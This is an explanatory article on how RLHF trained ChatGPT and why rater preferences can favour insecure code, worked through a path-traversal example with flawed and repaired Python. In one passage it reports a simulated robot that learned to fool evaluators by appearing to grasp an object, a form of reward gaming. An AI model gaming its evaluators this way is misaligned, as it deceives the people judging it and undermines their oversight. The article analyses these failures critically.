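# Reinforcement learning from human feedback in ChatGPT, and what it does and does not guarantee about the code it writes

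## What the training method is for, and what is asked of generated code

ChatGPT is a program that answers written requests in conversation, including requests to write, explain or repair code. The AI company OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022 and outlined its training in a short post that day, *Introducing ChatGPT* (2022). It is built on a language model, a statistical system that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. OpenAI shaped the model's behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and training makes the model more likely to produce the sort they prefer.

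Human preference is an indirect measure of code quality. A reader can like a program that fails when it is run, or one that works correctly until someone attacks it. How far RLHF can prevent either failure depends on what each training step rewards and on what "good code" means.

### From predicting text to answering requests

ChatGPT began as a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next token (a short piece of text, often a word or part of one) in a large body of text and code. According to AIwire (2022), OpenAI says the GPT-3.5 series, the family ChatGPT comes from, was trained on a blend of text and code from before the fourth quarter of 2021. Training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Over a very large number of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of programming,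 since the text after a function's first line is usually the rest of the function.

Predicting text is different from answering a request. OpenAI's January 2022 post *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives an example in which GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI base model, was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. It produced more requests of the same kind, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. This is a sensible prediction, because a page that contains one such request may well be a list of them. GPT-3 may still have been able to explain the moon landing, since the same post notes that carefully worded input could get it to perform many tasks.

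The gap exists for code too. Given the first line of a function, a base model continues with whatever usually follows such lines in its training text. If what usually follows has a flaw, the flawed code is the better prediction.

The text that a user supplies is the prompt, and the text that the model returns is the answer. Reinforcement learning has its own word for the model under training, the policy: a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. For a prompt x and an answer y made of n tokens, that probability is a product:

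π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If the first token of a two-token answer has probability 0.5, and the second has probability 0.4 given the first, the whole answer has probability 0.2. Training raises and lowers these probabilities but does not install rules, so an answer that training has made rare can still appear.

RLHF changes the probabilities of a model's answers in three steps, none of which requires anyone to run the code in those answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the steps for InstructGPT, ChatGPT's immediate predecessor. First, paid raters write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers train the base model to reproduce them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Then raters compare several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the developers train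 a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer the raters prefer. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the fine-tuned model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model.

OpenAI described this training as unlocking capabilities that GPT-3 already had. The procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training, which OpenAI said left limited room to teach the model anything new. Consistent with this, Ouyang and colleagues observed that InstructGPT could summarize code and answer questions about it, although such instructions were very rare in the fine-tuning data. If OpenAI's description is right, most of such a model's programming ability, and most of its bad programming habits, come from the base model, and the human feedback mainly selects among things the model could already write.

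### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Before the method was applied to language, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train simulated robots and players of Atari video games without the hand-written formula for success that reinforcement learning normally needs. A person watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and the policy (here a rule that takes what the robot senses and returns its next movement) learned to score well on the reward model. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its surroundings. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated figure that learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The researchers also spent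 two hours writing a reward formula by hand, but it produced a much less elegant flip.

The method's appeal is that it can be much easier to recognize a good backflip than to define one. Its characteristic weakness appeared in the same project, when a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera. It only appeared to be grasping the object, and the evaluators approved. The researchers fixed this case by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge, but as OpenAI noted at the time, the algorithm does only as well as the evaluator's intuition about which behaviour looks correct. Someone who reads a program without trying to break it can likewise approve code that only looks correct.

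Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, treating each token as one action of the policy. In 61% of comparisons, human judges preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those the posters had written. A model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, was preferred to the posters' summaries 43% of the time. In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended the approach to the wide range of tasks that people sent to OpenAI's models. Their raters preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those from a GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. They also preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

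ChatGPT came eight months later. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) says that it used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. Raters, whom OpenAI calls AI trainers, wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it converted to dialogue. The raters also ranked alternative answers by quality. OpenAI trained reward models on these rankings, ran PPO against them, and repeated the process several times.

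The post contains little else on the subject. OpenAI did not give the number of conversations, rankings or trainers. It also did not say how much of the data was code, or whether the trainers who ranked code also ran it. The figures that people quote (about 40 contractors, some tens of thousands of prompts) belong to InstructGPT, and applying them to ChatGPT is guesswork. OpenAI has since added a notice that ChatGPT has evolved substantially, so the post's outline describes the 2022 system.

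The post's list of limitations says that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers, and that this was hard to fix partly because, during reinforcement learning, "there's currently no source of truth". This problem is difficult to avoid for questions about history or medicine, but code has at least a partial source of truth, since a computer can run the program and compare the result with the right one. How much this check can establish depends on which property of the code is in question.

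### Correctness, security and quality

Functional correctness means that the code does what the user asked for on ordinary inputs. Programmers usually check it with tests, which pair chosen inputs with the results they should produce. Code is secure to the extent that it has no vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker make a program do what its owner did not intend. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a standard public list that numbers the types of flaw, so that researchers can count the same mistake across different programs. CWE-22, for instance, is path traversal, in which a program that should stay inside one directory accepts a file path that leads out of it.

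Quality is a looser term, used here to mean that the code is readable and maintainable, with clear names, a sensible structure and little needless repetition. It helps the next programmer who has to change the code.

Code can have any of these properties without the others. An unreadable function can be correct and secure, and a function that refuses every request is secure but useless. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) graded correctness and security separately in the work of 47 participants, mostly students. Of these, 33 had an assistant that ran on Codex, an earlier OpenAI model for code. One task called for a Python function that opens a file only if the file lies in a directory named /safedir. The researchers graded a solution as correct if it opened files inside /safedir, and as secure if neither of two standard tricks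 could make it open a file elsewhere. They conceded that this distinction is somewhat artificial, because the request itself contains the security requirement. Among participants with the assistant, 30% wrote a function that was correct but insecure, 6% wrote one that was correct and secure, and another 6% wrote one that was secure but did not work. Among the 14 participants without the assistant, 7% wrote a function that was correct but insecure and 21% wrote one that was correct and secure, but these percentages represent only one person and three people.

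Ordinary tests do not catch the insecure solutions because each test tries one input, and its author normally picks inputs that resemble real use. That is reasonable for checking correctness, which mostly concerns real use, but a secure program has to handle every input it could receive, because an attacker chooses the input. If one file path in a million gets past a check, a hundred tests with randomly drawn paths would find the flaw with a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰, or about one in ten thousand. An attacker needs only one such path and does not pick paths at random. A test can include a hostile input, but only if somebody thinks of the attack first.

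Perry and colleagues saw this happen on another of their tasks, writing a function that signs messages cryptographically. One participant received a correct but insecure function from the assistant, added a missing import, wrote tests for correctness, saw them pass and submitted the function. The most common mistake on that task among participants with the assistant was using a poor source of random numbers. A signature made with poor random numbers still passes verification, so a test that signs a message and verifies it doesn't detect the mistake.

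### The /safedir function, its flaw and its repair

The file-opening task has a second life in the literature. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, a study of models that review code, put the same request to a later version of ChatGPT, built on GPT-4, and used its answer as an illustration. Here is that answer in shortened form, with a built-in error type and with the final line, which the printed version omits, filled in:

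```python
import os

def get_file_object(path):
    safe_dir = os.path.abspath("/safedir")
    file_path = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not file_path.startswith(safe_dir):
        raise PermissionError("outside /safedir")
    return open(file_path)
```

The function `abspath` converts a path into a full path from the root of the file system and resolves any ".." (which means "go up one directory"). Then `startswith` checks whether that path begins with the characters "/safedir".

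The function works on ordinary inputs such as /safedir/notes.txt, which passes the check and is opened. It also blocks the best-known attack, because `abspath` reduces /safedir/../etc/passwd to /etc/passwd, which does not begin with "/safedir". This is better than much of the code Codex gave participants in the study by Perry and colleagues, which frequently checked how the path began but typically did not reduce it to a standard form first.

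The check can still be bypassed in two ways. First, it only compares text, so /safedir_other/keys.txt passes because it begins with "/safedir", even though the file is in a different directory. Second, /safedir may contain a symbolic link, a file-system entry that redirects to another location. If an entry named link points to /etc, then /safedir/link/passwd passes the check, but the operating system follows the link and opens /etc/passwd. The attacker needs a suitable link inside /safedir, such as one from an uploaded archive or one left by an administrator.

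A programmer who tested the function with a file inside /safedir, a file in /etc and a path containing ".." would see every test pass. The printed original is also pleasant to read, with descriptive names and a comment above each step. It does well on correctness and quality but is insecure. One printed answer doesn't show how often ChatGPT made this mistake, then or since.

The mistake also occurs outside exercises. In 2025, both holes were reported in the file server of the Model Context Protocol, a standard that connects AI models to outside tools and data. OSV's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, classifies the first as CWE-22. Cyber Security News' *Anthropic’s MCP Server Vulnerability* describes a case in which the server permitted access to a directory named allow_dir, and researchers used the matching prefix to reach a neighbouring directory named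 allow_dir_sensitive_credentials. The companion entry, OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), covers symbolic links and is classified as CWE-59. Neither entry attributes the faulty check to a language model.

The reviewing model of McAleese and colleagues flagged both problems in ChatGPT's answer. It suggested replacing `startswith` with `commonpath`, which finds the directories two paths share, or using a more robust method. Switching to `commonpath` without changing the rest of the code fixes only one of the problems. It blocks access to the neighbouring directory, because /safedir_other/keys.txt and /safedir share only the root. But `abspath` does not follow symbolic links, so /safedir/link/passwd still appears to be in /safedir, and the file still opens.

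A sounder version first resolves the path to the place where it really leads, with `realpath`, and only then compares whole directory names:

```python
import os

SAFE_DIR = os.path.realpath("/safedir")

def get_file_object(path):
    real_path = os.path.realpath(path)
    if os.path.commonpath([real_path, SAFE_DIR]) != SAFE_DIR:
        raise PermissionError("outside /safedir")
    return open(real_path)
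```

The three checks treat the four paths as follows, where link points to /etc:

| Path | `abspath` and `startswith` | `abspath` and `commonpath` | `realpath` and `commonpath` |
|---|---|---|---|
| /safedir/notes.txt | opens | opens | opens |
| /safedir/../etc/passwd | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| /safedir_other/keys.txt | opens | refuses | refuses |
| /safedir/link/passwd | opens | opens | refuses |

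Even the last column holds only if the attacker cannot write to /safedir while the program runs. The repaired function checks the path before opening the file, so an attacker with write access could replace a harmless file with a link in between. Closing that gap requires help from the operating system. On Linux, for example, a program can use `openat2` to open a file and forbid the path from leaving a given directory in a single operation.

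## Writing the training conversations

OpenAI's training for its assistants began with people writing the answers that the models should give. Each of these demonstrations is a prompt paired with an answer or, in ChatGPT's case, a whole conversation. Supervised fine-tuning continues the base model's training on the demonstrations, with the same objective of making the next token more probable. After enough examples of requests followed by answers, the model predicts an answer where it might earlier have predicted another request.

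### The loss and what it rewards

Developers measure the model's error on a demonstration with a loss, a number that training lowers. For a prompt x and a demonstrated answer y of n tokens, the loss is

L = −ln π(y₁ | x) − ln π(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − ln π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) = −ln π(y | x)

The loss is usually summed over only the answer's tokens, with the prompt serving as context. A two-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.69 + 0.92 = 1.61. If training raises those probabilities to 0.8 and 0.9, the loss falls to 0.33.

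The loss depends only on the probability of the exact text the rater wrote. The model therefore gets full credit for reproducing the rater's function even if it is flawed, and none for writing an equally good function with different variable names.

The flawed and repaired versions of the /safedir function differ in only a few places. After `os.path.`, for instance, the flawed version continues with `abspath` and the repaired one with `realpath`. Suppose a model gives `abspath` a probability of 0.7 at that point and `realpath` 0.1. The model computes these probabilities from a raw score for each possible token, and a demonstration pushes up the score of the token it contains in proportion to one minus that token's probability. The strength of the push is therefore 0.9 for a demonstration with `realpath` and 0.3 for one with `abspath`. Because the model gave `realpath` a lower probability,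 a single secure demonstration has three times the effect of a single insecure one.

That advantage disappears if insecure demonstrations are common enough. Suppose a share q of raters write `realpath` here and the rest write `abspath`. If p is the model's probability for `realpath`, the average loss at this point is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is lowest when p equals q. If q is 0.3, a well-trained model writes `realpath` three times in ten, or never if the program running it always picks the more probable token. A model that perfectly imitated the participants who worked without an AI assistant in the study by Perry and colleagues would write a correct and secure file-opening function only about 21% of the time.

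### InstructGPT's 12,725 prompts

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on 12,725 prompts with demonstrations. They hired about 40 raters through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data company. The raters wrote most of the prompts as well as the answers, because the project needed some plain instructions to start with and customers rarely sent them to the original GPT-3. The lengths below are in tokens and cover the training prompts and a smaller set that the researchers held back for checking.

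| | Prompts written by raters | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Average prompt length | 437 | 153 |
| Average answer length | 38 | 88 |
| Median answer length | 18 | 39 |

The count of 11,295 overstates the variety of the raters' prompts. Raters often wrote one instruction with several example questions and answers, and the researchers built several prompts from each such set. For example, an instruction to classify tweets, with five classified tweets, could yield five prompts, each with a different tweet as the question and the other four as worked examples. This probably explains why the raters' prompts are so long and the answers to them so short. All the answers together come to about 620,000 tokens, roughly the length of a handful of novels. Even the short /safedir function is longer than the median answer of either kind.

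The researchers trained the model for 16 epochs, or passes through the whole set. After the first epoch, its loss on the held-back demonstrations began to rise, normally a sign that a model is memorizing its examples. Yet further epochs improved both the reward model's scores and the raters' opinion of the answers. Ratings can improve while the loss gets worse because the loss only measures how likely the model was to choose the same words as one particular rater, and people can like an answer that is worded differently. For the later reinforcement learning, the researchers started from a different supervised model, trained for only two epochs with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in.

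Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took about 0.13% of the computation that had gone into GPT-3. Even so, raters preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to those of GPT-3, including when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt. They also preferred them to the answers of two GPT-3 models fine-tuned on about a million examples each from public collections of language tasks, although the set of demonstrations was much smaller. Ouyang and colleagues put this down partly to the contents of the public collections, which resembled real requests less closely than the demonstrations did. The collections focus on tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers asked for.

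### ChatGPT's two-sided conversations

The loss works the same way on the dialogues in which ChatGPT's trainers played both the user and the assistant. Each assistant reply can serve as an answer, with everything before it as the prompt, so a conversation with four such replies supplies four answers to imitate. A dialogue can also demonstrate how to respond to a follow-up question or admit a mistake, which a single answer cannot.

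Two features of the set-up could have affected any code in these dialogues. If a trainer accepted a flawed suggestion from the model, the model's own mistake entered the training data as an example to imitate. Trainers also played both sides, so they knew what the imaginary user wanted and had little reason to ask. In its launch post, OpenAI lists as a limitation that ChatGPT usually guessed what the user meant by an ambiguous request instead of asking. OpenAI does not attribute this to the two-sided dialogues in the post, but they are a plausible cause.

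ChatGPT did sometimes ask for clarification. In a sample conversation in the same post, a user pastes part of a program in the language Go and complains that an error never surfaces. ChatGPT asks for more context, then suggests that the program may hang because it never closes a channel, which Go uses to pass values between parts of a program that run at the same time. The answer reads like competent technical help, but its advice is wrong. The second statement of the user's code already arranges to close that channel. The line ChatGPT offers as a fix also misspells the channel's name, so the program would not compile. With the spelling corrected, the program would close the channel twice, which Go treats as a fatal error. Reinforcement learning had also shaped this answer, so the mistakes can't be attributed to the demonstrations.

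### Very little code, and a claim that it didn't matter

Ouyang and colleagues list ten categories of customer request, none of them for coding. The largest are generation of text (45.6%), open questions (12.4%) and brainstorming (11.2%). These percentages describe the prompts for the reward model, not the demonstrations. Some code could fall under other categories, since one illustrative classification prompt is a request to identify the language of a piece of Java code. But Ouyang and colleagues also state that code and languages other than English form a "tiny minority" of the fine-tuning data.

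The researchers took InstructGPT's ability to answer questions about code as a sign that its training in following instructions had generalized to tasks that people had barely supervised. In one example, they gave GPT-3 and InstructGPT a short Python function that computes binomial coefficients (the number of ways to choose r things from n) and asked for the purpose of a list in it named C. GPT-3 continued with four multiple-choice options. InstructGPT answered that C stores binomial coefficients while the function steps through different values of n and r.

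The researchers concede that this answer "isn't quite correct" but don't say why. Tracing the function by hand suggests a reason. For n = 4 and r = 2, the list starts as [1, 0, 0] and becomes [1, 1, 0], [1, 2, 1], [1, 3, 3] and finally [1, 4, 6], and the function returns the last number, 6. Each list is the start of a row of Pascal's triangle, and the function builds each row from the one before. The values of n and r never change. InstructGPT's explanation has the right topic and form, but it doesn't correctly describe how the function works.

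This is weak evidence about code. The researchers chose the prompt to illustrate the behaviour, although they did not select among the outputs, and they did not measure the behaviour across many prompts. They also note that GPT-3 answered this question about half the time. So the base model already had much of the ability, and fine-tuning made it more reliable at treating the prompt as a question to answer. The evidence is about explaining and summarizing code, and the claim of generalization does not extend to writing secure programs.

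### When the writer and the model know different things

Supervised training on more demonstrations would not simply remove the remaining errors. According to OpenAI's launch post, the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, while a demonstration reflects what the human demonstrator knows. "Knows" can be read loosely here to mean that the model reliably produces the information when it is relevant.

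An essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, works through the argument. Behaviour cloning is another name for training on demonstrations, and *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* considers what happens when the human knows more than the model. Such a person seldom needs to ask or check anything, and the model learns to ask and check just as seldom, although it lacks the information. If h stands for the missing fact, the model's answers follow the probability

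P(y | x) = Σₕ P(y | x, h) P(h | x)

A model that draws an answer from this distribution is in effect guessing h and then writing as confidently as someone who had looked it up. Suppose a rater who knows a programming library well calls one of its functions by name, without explanation. A model that has learned this style but gives the right name a probability of only 0.6 will write a wrong name four times in ten, just as confidently. The same thing happens if a rater tests a function and then writes that it works. The test isn't in the text, so the model can learn to write that a function works without learning to test it.

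The demonstrator can also know less than the model. The essay describes this case as generally less dangerous, because the model only copies a worse decision than it could have made itself. For code security, though, it may be the more troublesome case. A rater might not know, for example, that `startswith()` is an unsafe way to check a path. The base model may have read both the flawed check and warnings against it, and might write the sound version if a prompt mentions attackers. Training on the rater's demonstration makes the flawed version more likely and the sound version less likely, so the loss falls even though the model is learning to write worse code than it could have.

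Such a rater need not be careless. None of the four criteria by which Ouyang and colleagues selected InstructGPT's raters concerned programming, and even a conscientious rater could have copied the flaw from a guide to preventing it. OpenStack, an open-source project for running cloud services, publishes security advice for programmers. An older version of its page on path traversal, still available on OpenDev, the site that hosts the project's code, shows a `startswith()` check under the heading "Correct". In the bug report *Docs*, Felix Kaiser pointed out that if the permitted directory is /home/ad, the check also accepts a private key in /home/admin. Another contributor ran Kaiser's example, saw the check refuse the path and suspected a pasting error, but the result depends on the directory in which the program runs. A maintainer eventually replaced `startswith()` with `commonpath()`.

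The essay presents reinforcement learning as a partial remedy, because misplaced confidence lowers the reward. This works only if the reward reflects whether the answer was right, which it would not if it were based on the judgements of people who do not know about the flaw.

### What a demonstration of secure code would need

The current version of OpenStack's page *Restrict path access to prevent path traversal* is close to a good model for such a demonstration. It shows a vulnerable program, a web request that exploits it to read the system's password file, and code that confines access to one directory. It also shows a simpler design, in which users supply an identifier such as "01" and the program looks up the matching file in a fixed list. Finally, it explains what an attacker could do without these protections.

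If the demonstrations are meant to teach security by default, though, their prompts should not mention it. The model learns the probability of an answer given a prompt, so training that makes secure code likely after "write this so that it resists attack" does not necessarily make it likely after "write a function that opens a user's file". The default matters for requests of the second kind. The demonstrations would therefore have to pair ordinary requests with secure answers consistently, because the model learns how often answers are secure as well as what they contain.

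The answer should also explain what the rater knows about the code. For the /safedir task, it could say that a prefix check would accept /safedir_other, that the code resolves symbolic links before comparing directories, and that an attacker who can write to the directory might still get around the check. Without an explanation, a function that uses `realpath` teaches the model to write `realpath` in similar places. Explaining the reason gives the model some basis for telling where the check is needed and what it doesn't prevent. The code must still do its job, or the model will learn to write safe code that isn't useful.

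Covering the range of security flaws is harder. A demonstration about file paths gives little direct guidance on random numbers for cryptographic signatures, and the Common Weakness Enumeration lists hundreds of types of flaw, many of which look different in each programming language. People with security training would have to write the answers, which would be far longer than InstructGPT's averages of 38 or 88 tokens.

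### Abilities and style

Such a set might need thousands of examples or millions, depending on how much fine-tuning can change. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in its original training, and later training teaches it which format to use with users. They had fine-tuned a model into a capable assistant with 1,000 examples. OpenAI similarly described InstructGPT's training as unlocking abilities the model already had.

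Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made the idea measurable. Given a model θ, they define the complexity of a task T at a score δ as the length of the shortest program P that reaches the score with the model's help:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's parameters. If a very short program is enough for the model to do the task, the model already contained almost all the information the task requires. Without such a program, the open models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. These lengths are upper bounds, because nobody can compute the true minimum.

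The last few percentage points required a much larger program. A program of about 151 kilobytes brought the same model to 78.4%, and much larger ones barely improved on that. Critics of the hypothesis have emphasized this point. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work in which format and style stopped improving after about 100 examples, while reasoning continued to improve with more. Similarly, in its own experiments on a model with one billion parameters, minimal examples of form were enough for supervised fine-tuning, and reasoning improved during the reinforcement learning that followed.

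In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Hirata, Hong, Kailkhura and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the superficial part of alignment by changing only the final step, in which a model selects its next token. This reproduced much, but not all, of the effect of alignment training, especially on safety tasks. Mathematical reasoning needed deeper changes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that knowledge can be present in a model without being accessible from its last layer. Both groups found that a small intervention achieves a lot, so they disagree partly about what "superficial" means.

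In its review of earlier research, *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that forcing new facts into a model during supervised fine-tuning makes it make things up more often. That fits the essay's argument, since a demonstration full of facts the model lacks also teaches it to assert things it doesn't know.

These studies did not test the writing of secure code, which probably involves both kinds of task. If the base model can already produce `realpath` and `commonpath` on request, training mostly has to get it to choose them by default, and a modest number of good demonstrations might be enough. Working out how an attacker could defeat an unfamiliar program is more like the mathematics problems, where the first few examples brought large gains and later ones brought much smaller gains.

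## Ranking answers and training the reward model

Demonstrations are laborious because a person has to write each one. In the second step of OpenAI's method, raters only judge answers that a model has written. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the usual reason for collecting comparisons, which is that people can often compare two answers more easily and reliably than they can score each one. The reward model trained on these comparisons can then score answers no person has seen.

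### From one ranking to many pairs

For each InstructGPT prompt, Ouyang and colleagues sampled four to nine answers. Most came from supervised models, and some from models already trained with reinforcement learning. A rater scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7, filled in a short form about it, and then ranked all the answers from best to worst. The researchers encouraged ties between answers of similar quality.

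A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The training set had 33,207 prompts, 26,584 from customers and 6,623 written by raters. That makes between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped ties.

The reward model is itself a language model with a different last layer. Instead of probabilities for the next token, it outputs a single number, the score r(x, y) for an answer y to a prompt x. If y_w is the answer the rater preferred and y_l the other one, the loss for the pair is

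loss = −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns a difference in scores into the probability that the rater prefers y_w. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 1 point higher, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31.

Suppose a rater ranks four answers to the /safedir request. The rater puts the readable function with `startswith` first, not noticing that its prefix check can be bypassed. The sound version with `realpath` comes second, a function that opens any path comes third, and a refusal comes last. Suppose also that the reward model currently gives them scores of 0.8, 0.5, −0.2 and −1.0, in that order.

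| Preferred answer | Other answer | Difference | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix check | `realpath` | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Prefix check | No check | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Prefix check | Refusal | 1.8 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| `realpath` | No check | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| `realpath` | Refusal | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| No check | Refusal | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

The average loss is 0.33. Each pair raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to one minus the probability. Over the six pairs, these changes total +0.84 for the prefix check, +0.09 for `realpath`, −0.29 for no check and −0.63 for the refusal. From this ranking the reward model learns, correctly, to score a check above no check, but it also learns to score the flawed prefix check above the sound `realpath` check.

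### The assumption behind the loss

The loss comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) sets out, that every item has a hidden strength, and that the strengths of two items determine how often one beats the other:

P(i beats j) = e^(rᵢ) / (e^(rᵢ) + e^(rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

Training searches for the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. Statisticians would recognize this as logistic regression on differences in reward.

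Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score would not change the predictions. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scores until the raters' own demonstrations averaged 0. Because training uses only comparisons, the score is a poor guide to a program's absolute quality. If all nine sampled programs contain the same vulnerability, raters still rank one first, and training raises its score.

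The model also assumes that preferences are consistent with one another. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time, then A's reward is 1 higher than B's and B's is 1 higher than C's, so the model must predict that raters will prefer A to C 88% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists this consistency and the reliance on reward differences as the model's key assumptions, and notes that real preferences violate both. People might compare A with B on readability, B with C on thoroughness, and C with A on something else, and so prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. One rater's ranking can't contain such a cycle, but a cycle can appear when several raters' rankings are combined.

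For code, the more troublesome assumption of the Bradley-Terry model is that an even split among raters means the two answers are about equally good. Raters might also split evenly because only half of them noticed that one program was dangerous. The recorded choices and the fitted scores are the same in both cases.

### Why pairs from one prompt stay together

In earlier work on summarization, Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward model on comparisons between two summaries. Ranking up to nine answers at once produces data faster, but the resulting pairs overlap heavily. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, the pair of A and C adds no information about that rater's opinion.

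Ouyang and colleagues found that if they simply shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it memorized its training examples and became worse at predicting new judgements. An answer from a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the model could adjust to it eight times in a single pass through the data.

The researchers therefore put all the pairs from one prompt into a single batch element, the unit of data that training processes together. The model scores each of the nine answers once, and the 36 losses are computed from those scores and averaged. Averaging keeps a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with four. Accuracy on held-back comparisons improved considerably, and training took less computation because the model no longer processed the same answer separately for every pair. Each batch contained 64 prompts,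 or at most 2,304 comparisons. The researchers stopped training after one pass through the data because further passes soon led to overfitting again.

All the InstructGPT models, including the largest, with 175 billion parameters, used the same reward model of 6 billion parameters. Training a reward model of 175 billion parameters was less stable, and using one would have required much more computation during reinforcement learning. The reward model scored programs from their text, without running them. Ouyang and colleagues report that reward models of this size worked well in general, but they don't report how well theirs judged code.

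### Comparisons from ChatGPT's conversations

For ChatGPT, OpenAI took the comparisons from conversations between its trainers and the chatbot. It randomly selected messages the model had written and sampled several alternatives to each, which trainers then ranked. The prompt in each comparison was the conversation up to that point, so an answer could rank lower because it ignored something the user had said three messages earlier.

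ChatGPT's comparisons came from trainers' conversations with the chatbot, whereas most of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model came from customers. OpenAI picked the messages at random, so code appeared in the comparisons about as often as it came up in those conversations. OpenAI did not say whether trainers ranked the alternatives from their own conversations, which matters because only the trainer who made a request knew what it was meant to achieve.

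OpenAI reported that its trainers were biased towards longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and gave this as one reason why ChatGPT was often too wordy. The same bias could lead trainers to rank a program higher because it has more error handling, or merely because it has more comments.

### Who judged, and how far they agreed

The selection test for InstructGPT's raters focused on sensitive content, such as toxic, sexual or political text. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked model answers, and the researchers measured how often the candidates' flags and rankings agreed with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts and stated which topics or cultural groups they could judge sensitive speech about. The researchers used loose cutoffs of about 75% agreement for flagging and ranking, and an average mark of 6 out of 7 for the written answers.

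Nineteen raters answered a voluntary survey. Seventeen of them had a bachelor's or master's degree, but the published questions do not cover programming experience.

The raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. A separate group, hired from the same suppliers without the selection test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found 73% agreement between researchers comparing summaries, so InstructGPT's raters were not unusually inconsistent.

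Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model had learned something more general than the tastes of particular raters. They divided the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of raters in the fifth group with 69.6%. The reward model predicts a rater's choices about as well as another rater does.

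The reward model still had room for improvement. If we assume for simplicity that each rater independently makes the group's usual choice with the same probability p, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.726 when p is about 0.84. A model that always predicted the usual choice would then match an individual rater about 84% of the time.

None of these figures measures whether the raters were right. If no rater notices the hole in a prefix check, they can all prefer the flawed function, and a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will give it the higher score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that people make preference judgements under instructions and time pressure, and that a rater may reward confidence in a wrong answer. All five groups of raters had also passed the same selection test, so the model's ability to generalize from four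 groups to the fifth is no evidence that it would agree with security specialists.

Repeated judgements might have exposed such gaps, but for reasons of cost only one person judged most of the comparisons.

### What the raters were asked

While raters were producing training data, including the rankings the reward model learned from, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation of the models, it reversed this order and put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge the change and say the second order reflects what they really care about.

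The form for each answer had twelve fields. Besides overall quality, raters recorded whether the answer

- failed to follow the instruction,
- was inappropriate for a customer assistant,
- made things up,
- met the constraints in the prompt,
- contained sexual content,
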